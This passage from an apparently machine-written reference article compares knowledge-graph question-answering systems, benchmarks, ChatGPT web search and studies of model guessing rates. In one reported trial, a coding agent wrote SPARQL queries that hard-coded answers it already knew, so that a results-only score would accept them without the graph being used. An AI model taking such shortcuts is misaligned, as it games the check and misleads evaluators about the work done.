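If no query returns anything, Chatty-KG reports that the graph lacks the information instead of having the model guess. This prevents hallucinated answers, but the report is false when the cause is a mistake in an earlier step. In 2023 the same researchers criticised graph QA systems for leaving users unable to tell missing information from a system error.

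### Chatty-KG on single questions

The table gives F1 scores on the benchmarks from 2023 and on LC-QuAD 1.0.

| Benchmark | KGQAn | EDGQA | Chatty-KG with GPT-4o | Chatty-KG with Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALD-9 (DBpedia) | 44.1 | 32.0 | 49.7 | 48.5 |
| LC-QuAD 1.0 (DBpedia) | 51.7 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| YAGO | 55.6 | 41.4 | 78.8 | 82.1 |
| DBLP | 54.8 | 8.0 | 80.4 | 71.0 |
| MAG | 50.1 | 4.0 | 71.9 | 58.5 |

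GPT-4o and Gemini appear here only as parts of Chatty-KG. The paper has no scores for either model answering these questions from memory.

With GPT-4o, Chatty-KG beat the older systems KGQAn and EDGQA on every benchmark. It led KGQAn by 22 to 26 points on YAGO, DBLP and MAG, but by less than 6 on the two DBpedia sets. On LC-QuAD 1.0 it led EDGQA by only 1.4 points. These scores are probably all macro-averages, because Chatty-KG's recall, like KGQAn's, is just under the share of questions it answered. That would make this comparison fairer than the 2023 comparison with ChatGPT.

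Chatty-KG also solved more questions than KGQAn. It solved 77 of 100 on YAGO, 77 on DBLP and 76 on MAG, compared with 68, 54 and 53 for KGQAn. On QALD-9 it solved 65 of 150, three more than KGQAn. ChatGPT's first replies in 2023 were right on 88 of the same 150 questions, so a chatbot with no graph may still do better on general knowledge than one that can use only the graph.

QALD-9 is hard partly because DBpedia does not arrange its facts the way people ask about them. Answering "Who killed Caesar?" requires the entry for the assassins of Julius Caesar, so a system that links the name to Caesar himself starts from the wrong entry. This also makes counting questions harder. Chatty-KG solved 2 of QALD-9's 13 counting questions but 16 of MAG's 17, probably because MAG stores many such totals as plain values that a query can read.

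Chatty-KG is also faster than KGQAn, taking 3.1 seconds per question on MAG against 19.4, partly because it runs up to ten times fewer queries. Answering all 150 QALD-9 questions with GPT-4o cost $0.88. Chatty-KG translates questions in other languages into English first, and its F1 on QALD-9 was 49.3 in English and 49.1 in Hindi. In March 2023, ChatGPT's accuracy was 66% in English but only 21% in Hindi.

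### Chatty-KG in conversation

KGQAn and EDGQA cannot follow a conversation, so for dialogues the team compared Chatty-KG with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answering from memory, and with CONVINSE and EXPLAIGNN, two conversational systems built for Wikidata. A program generated 20 dialogues from each graph, with about five questions per dialogue. The score is the percentage of questions for which the top answer was right.

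| Graph | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Better of CONVINSE and EXPLAIGNN | Chatty-KG with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | 49.5 | 41.8 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| DBpedia | 30.9 | 25.5 | 29.8 | 34.0 |
| YAGO | 27.9 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 65.1 |
| DBLP | 24.4 | 13.3 | 28.9 | 83.3 |

Chatty-KG's lead over GPT-4o is five questions out of 91 on Wikidata and three out of 94 on DBpedia, which could easily be chance. The gaps on YAGO and DBLP are far too large to be chance. GPT-4o's 24% on DBLP may overstate its knowledge, since 27 of the 90 questions have yes-or-no answers that a model can guess. The paper's DBLP figures for Chatty-KG are inconsistent, because 83.3% means 75 correct answers but the breakdown by question type totals 67. Either total is at least three times GPT-4o's 22.

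Chatty-KG is less accurate when it has to follow a conversation. When it received the same questions already worded to stand alone, its F1 was 3 points higher on Wikidata, 4 on DBpedia and about 12 on YAGO and DBLP.

### KGVoyager counts one author's papers

Chatty-KG takes every question through the same steps, while KGVoyager lets a language model choose which tools to use. The model can search for types, relations and entities by name, look at how a relation or an entity connects to the rest of the graph, and run queries. *KGVoyager* includes a full run on DBLP in which the agent makes ten tool calls to count Jake Grozdanovski's papers at the International Conference on Software and Data Technologies (ICSOFT).

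| Call | What the agent did | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched the types for "author" | `Creator` |
| 2 | Searched the types for "paper" | `Publication` |
| 3 | Searched the types for "conference" | `Conference` |
| 4 | Searched the relations for "author" | `authoredBy` |
| 5 | Searched the relations for "published" | Only relations for journals and books |
| 6 | Looked up the conference by name | Its identifier, `icsoft` |
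| 7 | Looked up the person by name | His identifier, `9368` |
| 8 | Listed the relations attached to the conference | `publishedInStream`, which points to the conference |
| 9 | Searched for that relation | Confirmation that it links publications to venues |
| 10 | Ran the counting query | 1 |

With readable names in place of the identifiers, the final query is roughly this:

```
SELECT (COUNT(?paper) AS ?n) WHERE {
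  ?paper  authoredBy         Jake_Grozdanovski ;
          publishedInStream  ICSOFT .
}
```

Few people would guess the relation name `publishedInStream`, and a search for "published" did not return it. The agent found it by opening the conference's entry and reading the relations listed there. This method can still lead to errors, because DBLP also has a `publishedIn` relation. On another question, KGVoyager used `publishedInStream` where the gold query had `publishedIn`.

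### KGVoyager against GRASP

*GRASP* (Walter and Bast, 2025) similarly lets a language model explore a graph by running queries and searching for identifiers and values. It reported the best results so far on several Wikidata benchmarks without any training. The KGVoyager evaluation ran both systems on four specialist graphs, with four language models and three runs of each. It gave GRASP the index it needs, even where that index could not have been built from the public endpoint.

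| Graph | Questions | KGVoyager, F1 | GRASP, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Models (climate research papers) | 108 | 69.8 | 67.2 |
| SOCKG (carbon in soil) | 98 | 71.3 | 68.9 |
| DREAM-KG (local government services) | 88 | 49.7 | 46.9 |
| DBLP, with questions from DBLP-QuAD | 100 | 67.5 | 60.8 |
| Average | | 64.6 | 60.9 |

KGVoyager cost 38% less on average and took 24% less time, but it was 20% slower on DBLP. DBLP-QuAD's questions come from templates and mostly name a particular paper or person, which GRASP can find with one lookup in its index.

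The leads on the first three graphs are under 3 points on about 100 questions each, too small to be strong evidence of which design is better. The choice of model mattered far more. Averaged over the four graphs, KGVoyager's F1 was 78.2 with GPT-6 Sol, a commercial model from 2026, and 41.9 with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. On SOCKG, the team also gave the same models a text file of the graph's full schema, a plain text search and a way to run queries. This simple setup scored 8 points below KGVoyager on average, but most of the gap came from GPT-OSS-120B and the smallest model, Muse Glimmer 30B. For the other two models, KGVoyager's special tools added less than 2 points on average.

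KGVoyager's score of 67.5 on DBLP can't usefully be compared with the 2023 scores, when KGQAn had an F1 of 54.8 and ChatGPT's best was 6.7. The 2023 test used 100 questions written by students, while KGVoyager's used 100 from a different benchmark, DBLP-QuAD. The copies of the database also differ. GRASP's index of the newer copy lists 140.9 million items, while the copy the Chatty-KG team used has about 18 million entities. KGVoyager's score also uses a version of F1 that compares rows of the result table, and it is an average over one strong model and three weaker ones. Chatty-KG's 80.4 can be compared with KGQAn's score because it comes from the 2023 questions. The KGVoyager and Chatty-KG teams didn't test their systems against each other.

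### The TEXT2SPARQL challenge of 2026

In the TEXT2SPARQL contest, outside organisers set the questions and score the entries. TEXT2SPARQL Challenge (2026) announced the results of the second edition on 13 May. That edition had 50 questions on DBpedia, in English and Spanish, and 50 on a graph about a company's products and staff, in English and German. The organisers built the company graph from scratch for the first edition in 2025, so a model could not have learned its contents from Wikipedia or ordinary web pages.

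SPARQL-LLM, which puts retrieved examples and schema in the prompt, won all four categories of the 2026 TEXT2SPARQL challenge. Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026) give the F1 scores in *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge*, and their fuller paper on the system lists the models used in each entry. The table shows the best version from each of the five teams.

| System | Language model | DBpedia, English | DBpedia, Spanish | Company, English | Company, German |
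|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARQL-LLM | GPT-5.2 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 85.1 | 81.0 |
| ARUQULA | GPT-4.1 mini | 61.4 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 62.3 |
| GRASP | GPT-5.4 mini | 33.0 | 32.9 | 52.6 | 48.9 |
| Liber AI | Claude Sonnet | 32.4 | 37.3 | 32.2 | 35.1 |
| IRIS | Qwen 3.5 | 29.0 | 29.1 | 29.0 | 14.6 |

SPARQL-LLM's widest lead was on the Spanish questions. Its team spent less than $3 on model calls for the whole contest, or at most 1.5 cents a question, counting each language version separately.

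SPARQL-LLM, the winner, had advantages besides its design. It used GPT-5.2, a larger and newer model than the one behind ARUQULA, which came second. The 2026 questions were new, but the graph was not entirely new to the system, because GPT-5.2's training data runs to August 2025, after the first contest, and SPARQL-LLM's prompts could draw on the 50 company questions from 2025 and their queries.

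A fairer test of the design comes from the 2025 contest, though the team ran it after the contest had ended. Smeros and colleagues report that SPARQL-LLM's F1 on the Spanish DBpedia questions was 24% higher than that of the contest's winner, which also used GPT-4o. But SPARQL-LLM's prompts included examples from LC-QuAD and the QALD series. According to Tramp (2025), in *First International TEXT2SPARQL Challenge*, the organisers had generated that year's DBpedia questions from the same two sources. The organisers had suggested these example sets, so the team broke no rule, but some of the examples may have closely resembled the test questions.

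Those 2025 questions also had the kinds of faults that the 2025 audit had found in older benchmarks. The organisers reviewed and corrected all 100 before the contest, but Smeros and colleagues still found 11 faulty gold queries. One question asks for the country with the highest population, and its gold answer is Mudikandam, an Indian village that DBpedia lists as having 9.2 quintillion inhabitants. Another asks when Apollo 11 landed on the moon, and its gold answer is the launch date.

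An agent can also pass a contest like this without using the graph. Meyer (2026), a member of the ARUQULA team, tried the coding agent Claude Code on the task and judged it good but inefficient. When asked for the mayor of the biggest city in Saxony, the agent wrote one query that looked up the mayor of Leipzig, having supplied the city itself, and another that only returned the name Burkhard Jung. Both are valid SPARQL, and a score based on results alone would accept them. Chatty-KG cannot take these shortcuts because a program assembles its queries from the graph's own relations. GRASP and KGVoyager let the model write the query, so they could take the same shortcuts on any fact the model already knows.

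### Letting the graph rank the model's answers

In all of these systems the graph supplies the answer. It can also judge answers that the model proposes. Salnikov, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, start from the fact that a model's first answer is often wrong while the right one is somewhere among its next 10 to 40. Their method has four steps:

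1. The language model writes many different answers to the question. The search method penalises near-duplicates, so that the list has some variety.
2. For each candidate, a program finds the shortest paths in Wikidata between the entities in the question and the candidate, and merges them into a small graph.
3. The program describes this small graph in numbers, such as how many entities it has and how central the candidate is, and in words.
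4. A separate trained model, the ranker, scores each candidate, and the one with the highest score becomes the answer.

One of their example questions is which star of *Titanic* was born in Los Angeles. The small graph for Leonardo DiCaprio links him directly to Los Angeles through his place of birth and to *Titanic* through the film's cast list. An actor from the film who was born elsewhere would be linked to Los Angeles only by a longer route.

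The team tested this on Mintaka, leaving out the yes-or-no and counting questions because their answers are not Wikidata entities. The best ranker clearly improved the answers of two older models from the T5 family. The gains were smaller with Mixtral, a stronger model, and some of the simpler rankers made its answers worse by replacing correct first choices. Models have improved a great deal since Mixtral, so a ranker probably has less to correct today on questions about well-known things.

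Turning the small graphs into sentences introduced errors too. One text generator wrote that DiCaprio "played the role of Jack Sparrow in the film Titanic". Another received triples that listed Louisa May Alcott and the fictional Ramona Quimby as female, but wrote that both were men. The generator with better scores on a standard benchmark gave the ranker worse input, because it left out more of the entities and made up more.

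Reranking has a lower maximum accuracy than querying, because it can only choose among answers the model proposed. It is therefore of little use on private or obscure subjects, where the model is unlikely to propose the right answer. A path in the graph is also weak evidence that an answer is right, since almost any two entities in Wikidata are connected somehow. For example, the shortest path between Yuri Gagarin and China runs through Japan.

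### What works on an unfamiliar graph

In 2023, ChatGPT failed on DBLP and MAG because it did not know the facts, and EDGQA failed because it was built for DBpedia. The newer systems often do better on unfamiliar graphs. Chatty-KG scored far higher on DBLP and MAG than on QALD-9, and SPARQL-LLM did better on the company graph than on DBpedia. The DBpedia questions may be harder, but Chatty-KG's dialogue questions allow a closer comparison because the same program generated them for every graph. The table gives Chatty-KG's F1 on the standalone versions of these questions.

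| Graph | Number of different relations | Chatty-KG, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 60,736 | 56.8 |
| Wikidata | 12,943 | 69.5 |
| YAGO | 259 | 83.0 |
| DBLP | 167 | 89.5 |

Chatty-KG did better the fewer relations a graph had. Four graphs are too few to prove that the number of relations was the cause, but it is plausible, because a graph with many relations may store the same kind of fact under several of them. DBpedia links Intel to its founders through `founder`, `founders` and `foundedBy`, so a query that uses only one may miss founders listed under the others. The company graph, by contrast, has only 30 relations.

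Other entrants in the contest had the same problem. In *Towards Researcher Agents for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Soru and Oyewale, 2026), a language model rewrote the instructions and code of Liber AI's agent through nine versions. Every version got the overall form of the query right in at least half the cases, and details such as counting in about 80% or more, but none got more than 31% of the relations right. Some of these misses were arguable. When asked how many authors had written science fiction novels, the agent used `genre` and returned 1,116, while the gold query used `literaryGenre` and returned 2,892. Soru and Oyewale consider both readings defensible.

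Systems also differ in what an engineer must prepare before anyone can ask the first question about a new graph.

| System | What it needs first |
|---|---|
| EDGQA | Search indexes of the graph's entities and relations, which took 103 hours for MAG with one of its tools |
| GRASP | An index of every entity, which takes up 21 GB for DBLP |
| KGVoyager | A list of the entity types, which takes up 2.7 KB for DBLP, and a list of the relations |
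| SPARQL-LLM | The schema and, ideally, example questions with their queries |
| Chatty-KG | Nothing, since it searches the labels through the endpoint |
| Search-on-Graph-R1 | Thousands of questions with gold queries, for training |

GRASP's requirement rules out many real graphs. *KGVoyager* tested 28 endpoints from a US catalogue of public knowledge graphs. With the database engine the catalogue then used, the list of types could be built for 19 of them but the index of entities for only 6. With the engine the catalogue plans to adopt, the numbers were 27 and 0. The test did not cover the list of relations, which KGVoyager also downloads the first time it searches for relations.

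Loading a whole graph into a general document search tool is no easier. Microsoft's GraphRAG turns a collection of text into a graph that a language model can search. In the Chatty-KG experiments, indexing DBLP for GraphRAG required over 80 hours and a machine with 512 GB of memory. GraphRAG then had an F1 of 39.0, about half of Chatty-KG's.

SPARQL-LLM needs little storage but depends on good examples, and its F1 fell sharply when Smeros and colleagues removed the examples. The company graph came with no documentation, so a second language model had to write extra example questions. Simple generated examples were usable, but complicated ones made the results worse. SPARQL-LLM also did better on the company graph the more of the schema it received. On DBpedia, the most common quarter of the schema was enough, presumably because the model had already learned the rest.

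*Search-on-Graph-R1* instead trains a small model for one graph. Its 8-billion-parameter agent learned to search Freebase from questions paired with gold queries. It then correctly answered 90.0% of GrailQA's questions, compared with 24.6% for the same model without this training or the graph. But the agent received the correct starting entities with each question, and its developers tested it only on Freebase. Their method also requires gold queries, which few companies would have for their own data.

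One limitation of KGVoyager is that it relies on a standard way of recording each entity's type, while Wikidata, one of the largest public graphs, uses its own. In tests with four models, there were 156 cases, about 10% of all combinations, in which a model scored zero on a question in all three runs. In 50 of these, mostly with smaller models, the agent gave up after being mostly stuck in the search phase for 20 steps. In 9 it picked the wrong entity, in one case a different author from the one in the gold query. In 28 the answer was essentially right but in the wrong form, such as a paper's identifier where the gold answer had its title.

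Specialist questions that need long queries remain hard even for well-prepared systems. UniProt is a public graph of proteins whose curators publish example questions with queries. Some of these queries have ten times as many triple patterns as those in the contest. SPARQL-LLM had an F1 of 41.4 on 126 of these questions, although it could consult the other examples while answering. GRASP scored 20.7 on 50 UniProt questions, but it used a much smaller copy of the graph, so the two results do not show which system is better.

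## Up-to-date and correct answers since ChatGPT gained web search

A system that queries a graph can return a new fact as soon as somebody adds it to the graph. ChatGPT could not look up new facts in early 2023, so the closing table of Omar and colleagues' February study has "No" for ChatGPT and "Yes" for KGQAn in the row for recent information. The "No" is out of date now that ChatGPT has web search. The "Yes" holds only if the graph is kept current, and two of the graphs in the 2023 tests had stopped changing before the tests began.

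### Recent information in the February 2023 study

Omar and colleagues argued, based on how the two programs work, that KGQAn returns whatever its endpoint currently holds, while ChatGPT "will require further training" whenever the facts change.

The researchers didn't measure either claim. Doing so would have required questions about recently changed facts and a graph updated since those changes. The benchmarks used frozen graphs, so this wasn't possible. The researchers also ignored answers that weren't in the graph, which discarded any evidence that ChatGPT had newer information.

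The reasoning was sound for ChatGPT in February 2023 but not for all language models. The paper's background section mentions an exception, WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web. Searching doesn't change what a model has stored, but it lets the model retrieve updated information, much as KGQAn does from a knowledge graph.

### How ChatGPT search works

Some versions of ChatGPT could browse the web by October 2023. OpenAI announced ChatGPT search on 31 October 2024, describing it as a much better way of searching (*Introducing ChatGPT search*, 2024). At first it was mainly for paying users. OpenAI opened it to all logged-in users on 16 December and to everyone, without an account, on 5 February 2025.

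ChatGPT searches the web automatically depending on the question, and users can also start a search by clicking an icon. The results come from outside search companies and from publishers that have agreements with OpenAI. At launch, a version of GPT-4o with extra training handled these results. ChatGPT's replies link to their sources, so users can check where a fact came from, which they could not do with ChatGPT in early 2023.

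Web search lets ChatGPT report a changed fact without retraining, provided that a web page reports the change, ChatGPT runs a search, the search finds the page and the model interprets it correctly. ChatGPT may not search when a fact looks settled. For example, if it learned the name of a town's mayor in training, it may give that name and miss the result of last month's election.

Newer models have more recent knowledge, but a gap remains. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 with knowledge up to April of that year, according to the page *GPT-6 Astra* by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. A model also needs some knowledge to search well. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the firm's announcement of its own knowledge test, gives the example of "MCP", which means Model Context Protocol in a software question. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence"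 instead.

### What search added in 2023

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, measured the effect of search a year and a half before OpenAI's launch. Researchers and freelancers wrote questions for a benchmark called FreshQA, and the team tested models on 500 of them, about 125 of each of four kinds:

- **Never-changing:** which breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping.
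- **Slow-changing:** how many vehicle models Tesla offers.
- **Fast-changing:** which game most recently won the Spiel des Jahres, a German prize for board games.
- **False-premise:** in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he did not play.

The team tested every system on the same day, 26 April 2023. To add search to GPT-4, they used a method they call FreshPrompt:

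1. A program sends the question, unchanged, to Google.
2. It collects the ordinary results, related questions that other people had asked, and any direct answer or knowledge graph entry that Google displays.
3. It sorts these from oldest to newest and keeps the last ten.
4. It puts five worked examples, the ten results and the question into the prompt, in that order.

The researchers scored the replies by hand. Under their strict rule, a reply counted as correct only if everything in it was true and up to date. Two of them separately scored the same 100 replies and agreed on 96%. The table gives the percentage of correct replies under the strict rule. "Google alone" means the direct answer that Google displayed or, if there was none, the text under the top result.

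| Questions | GPT-4 alone | Google alone | GPT-4 with search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | 64.3 | 68.3 | 94.4 |
| Slow-changing | 4.0 | 46.4 | 77.6 |
| Fast-changing | 12.0 | 32.0 | 59.2 |
| False-premise | 33.9 | 11.3 | 71.0 |
| All | 28.6 | 39.6 | 75.6 |

GPT-4 with search results did far better than either GPT-4 or Google alone, but the 47-point gain over GPT-4 alone overstates what fresh information contributed. The strict rule gave no credit for refusals or for most answers that began with a warning about the model's cutoff date, and GPT-4 alone refused to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions. Under a looser rule that judged only the main answer, the gain was 31 points, from 46.4% to 77.8%. The search prompt also included worked examples, which GPT-4 alone did not get. These probably explain part of the 30-point gain on questions whose answers never change.

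Even with search, GPT-4 was wrong on about 40% of the questions whose answers change quickly. Its overall score rose from 61.4% with one search result to 77.6% with fifteen. But the program searched only once per question, while later systems can search again after reading what they find.

GPT-4's score fell by only 3.2 points without the direct answer, related questions and other material that Google adds to its ordinary search results. Some of that material came from Google's knowledge graph, so on these questions the structured facts added little to ordinary web pages.

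A model can answer some questions about recent events correctly from outdated knowledge. Vu and colleagues point out that *Succession* held the latest Emmy for best drama at the time but had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could name it without knowing about the newer award. A test of whether answers are up to date should therefore use questions whose answers have changed.

### Using Wikidata as the answer key

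DyKnow, a 2024 test by Mousavi and colleagues, uses Wikidata to check whether a model's knowledge is current. It gives a model sentences to complete, such as "The president of Italy is", and sorts the answers into correct, outdated and incorrect. The outdated category separates a model whose knowledge has aged from one that never had the fact. This distinction is useful for comparing ChatGPT with a graph QA system, because retraining or search can fix an outdated answer but may not fix an incorrect one.

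*Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) reports how well DyKnow sorts replies. Five graduate students checked 1,000 replies from eight models, with at least two students reading each reply. Only 67% of the replies that DyKnow had marked correct passed the check. The share rose to 98% when the models also had to state when the fact began and the date was scored too. A model can apparently name the right person but be wrong about when that person took office.

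DyKnow's "incorrect" label was its least reliable. Only 32% of the replies with that label were actually incorrect, or 58% when the dates also counted. Wikidata can supply an up-to-date answer key, but a program that only compares names will misjudge many replies.

### Assistants and the news

Search also doesn't guarantee that an assistant reports its sources faithfully. Voronoi, a site for data graphics, cites tests by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, in which AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases evaluated, across several languages and regions. Misrepresenting a story is a broader failing than giving an outdated fact, so this figure is a poor guide to how often an assistant would get a single date or name wrong. But the tests show that an assistant can get current events wrong even when a news organisation has published the facts.

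### A graph is only as current as its last update

Graph QA systems are also limited by when their graph was last updated. According to Xu and colleagues, Freebase, the source of the answers in WebQSP, GrailQA and several other benchmarks, has been shut down since 2015. Its outdated facts are one reason the 2025 audit found so many faulty gold answers. Developers still use Freebase in systems such as Search-on-Graph-R1, which is good at finding facts as they stood in 2015.

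Microsoft stopped updating the Microsoft Academic Graph at the end of 2021, more than a year before the February 2023 study. OpenAlex, a free successor run by a nonprofit, carries on much of its content, but a system connected to the old graph cannot find a paper from 2023. KGQAn far outperformed ChatGPT on this graph, but its facts could be no more recent than ChatGPT's.

Omar and colleagues note that a system's ability to stay up to date also depends on the kind of index it uses. KGQAn uses the text index that the database engine maintains, so it can find a new entity once the engine has indexed it. EDGQA and GRASP use indexes built in advance, which lack any new person or paper until the next rebuild. Rebuilding can take days on a large graph, so few users would do it often.

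Wikidata is the best case for graph QA systems because volunteers and programs edit it continuously, but the number of edits does not show how long a changed fact stays wrong. Wikidata holds about 1.5 billion statements, according to *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024). At 500,000 edits a day, each to a different statement, it would take about eight years to edit every statement once. Most statements never need to change, and editors probably notice a new head of government quickly, but a change of mayor in a small town could go unrecorded for much longer.

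Knowledge graphs also contain errors. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* describes the erroneous share as "a small portion" and presents a way to find the errors. For general knowledge, a program searches the web for documents about a Wikidata statement, and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters judges the statement against them. For biochemistry, GPT-4 reads the references in the Wikipedia article linked to the entry. This method uses a language model with web access to check a graph, rather than using a graph to correct a chatbot.

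### How often current models guess

When a model answering from memory lacks a fact, it can indicate this or make something up. In an example from Xu and colleagues, GPT-3 named Germany as Europe's most populous country, although the answer is Russia. They observe that GPT-3's answers sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models guess. The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Models answer from memory, so the results don't describe ChatGPT with search turned on.

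The firm's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines it like this:

guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Right answers don't appear in the formula at all. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right. Three invented models, each answering 1,000 questions, show what this means:

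| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Guessing rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 120 | 80 | 60% | 12% |
| B | 300 | 420 | 280 | 60% | 42% |
| C | 300 | 70 | 630 | 10% | 7% |

Models A and B have the same guessing rate, but B gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Model C answers no more questions correctly than B, but it is much safer to use because it usually declines to answer instead of guessing.

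Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The table also lists other recent models for comparison. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | maximum | about 57%, calculated below |
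| GPT-6.2 Sol | maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

The figures for Opus 5.5 and for Carbon at high effort come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The figure for Fable 5.2 follows from two published scores. The model answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrong, which is 57% of the 21% it did not answer correctly. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

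So the most accurate model on this test guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer, but is wrong on only about one question in eight. GPT-6.2 Astra, which is second in accuracy, got less than 79% right and guessed on 59% of the rest, so it must have been wrong on more than 12% of all the questions. A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has a rate of 8%, one of the lowest on the list.

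Guessing has become less of a problem over the past year. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. OpenAI's guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It later rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the rise coincided with a new version of the test, which dropped questions that had become too easy. That change should lower accuracy but barely affect the guessing rate, which doesn't count right answers, so GPT-6.2 Astra probably does guess somewhat more than GPT-6 Astra.

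The same formula works for the ChatGPT of early 2023, because Omar and colleagues recorded wrong answers and non-answers separately for two benchmarks. On the academic questions of MAG, its guessing rate was about a third in each of the three runs. On the general questions of QALD-9, it was 31% in the first run but 85% and 88% in the next two, after the team pressed the "regenerate response" button. These rates can't be compared directly with those of 2026, since the questions were different. But they show how much one model's rate can vary, and that ChatGPT was more likely to guess about famous people and places than about obscure researchers.

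### Rewarding and prompting a model to decline

The scoring of a benchmark affects whether guessing pays. Tan and colleagues' program in March 2023 gave a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a refusal, so a model could only gain by guessing. The net score on AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for each wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns on average

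p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is positive only if p is above one half. A model that wants the best score should answer when it is more likely right than wrong, and decline otherwise. For medical or legal facts, where a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one, even this penalty is probably too light.

Telling a model to be careful can make its answers worse. Vu and colleagues added a line to their search prompt asking the model to check whether the question's premise was valid.

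| Model with search results | False-premise questions | Other questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.3% | 62.5% | 56.0% |
| GPT-3.5, told to check the premise | 59.7% | 27.1% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 77.1% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4, told to check the premise | 77.4% | 74.2% | 75.0% |

With the instruction, GPT-3.5 caught many more false premises but lost more than half of its correct answers to ordinary questions, presumably because it rejected true premises. GPT-4 was much better at telling true premises from false ones. It gained 6 points on false-premise questions and lost 3 on ordinary ones, so its total score hardly changed.

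### When a query returns nothing

When the graph lacks a fact, a graph QA system returns an empty result rather than making up an answer. But an empty result may only mean that the query failed.

Failed queries caused nearly all the missing answers on the 2023 benchmarks, because the gold answers came from the same graph the systems were querying. Klager and Polleres likewise attributed the empty results of ChatGPT's Wikidata queries mostly to wrong identifiers rather than missing facts.

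The Baltic question from the first part of this reference shows how an engineer can find the cause. Suppose a system writes the first line of the query in the direction the question suggests, with the straits flowing into the sea:

```
SELECT ?sea WHERE {
  Danish_straits  outflow      ?sea .
  ?sea            nearestCity  Kaliningrad .
}
```

This query returns nothing, although the graph holds both facts. Running each line separately shows which one is wrong. The second line returns the Baltic Sea and the Vistula Lagoon, so Kaliningrad and `nearestCity` are correct. The first line returns nothing. A query for every triple that contains the Danish Straits then shows that `outflow` points the other way. If that query had returned no triple linking the straits to a sea, the fact would be missing from the graph. An agent such as KGVoyager can run these checks itself.

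An empty result can also be the right answer. A query for the round in which Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open should return nothing, because he did not play. Omar and colleagues noted that benchmarks contained few unanswerable questions, and they wanted future graph chatbots to recognise such questions and suggest where else to look. To do that for the Djokovic query, a system would have to check whether he entered the tournament before reporting that it has no record of his defeat.
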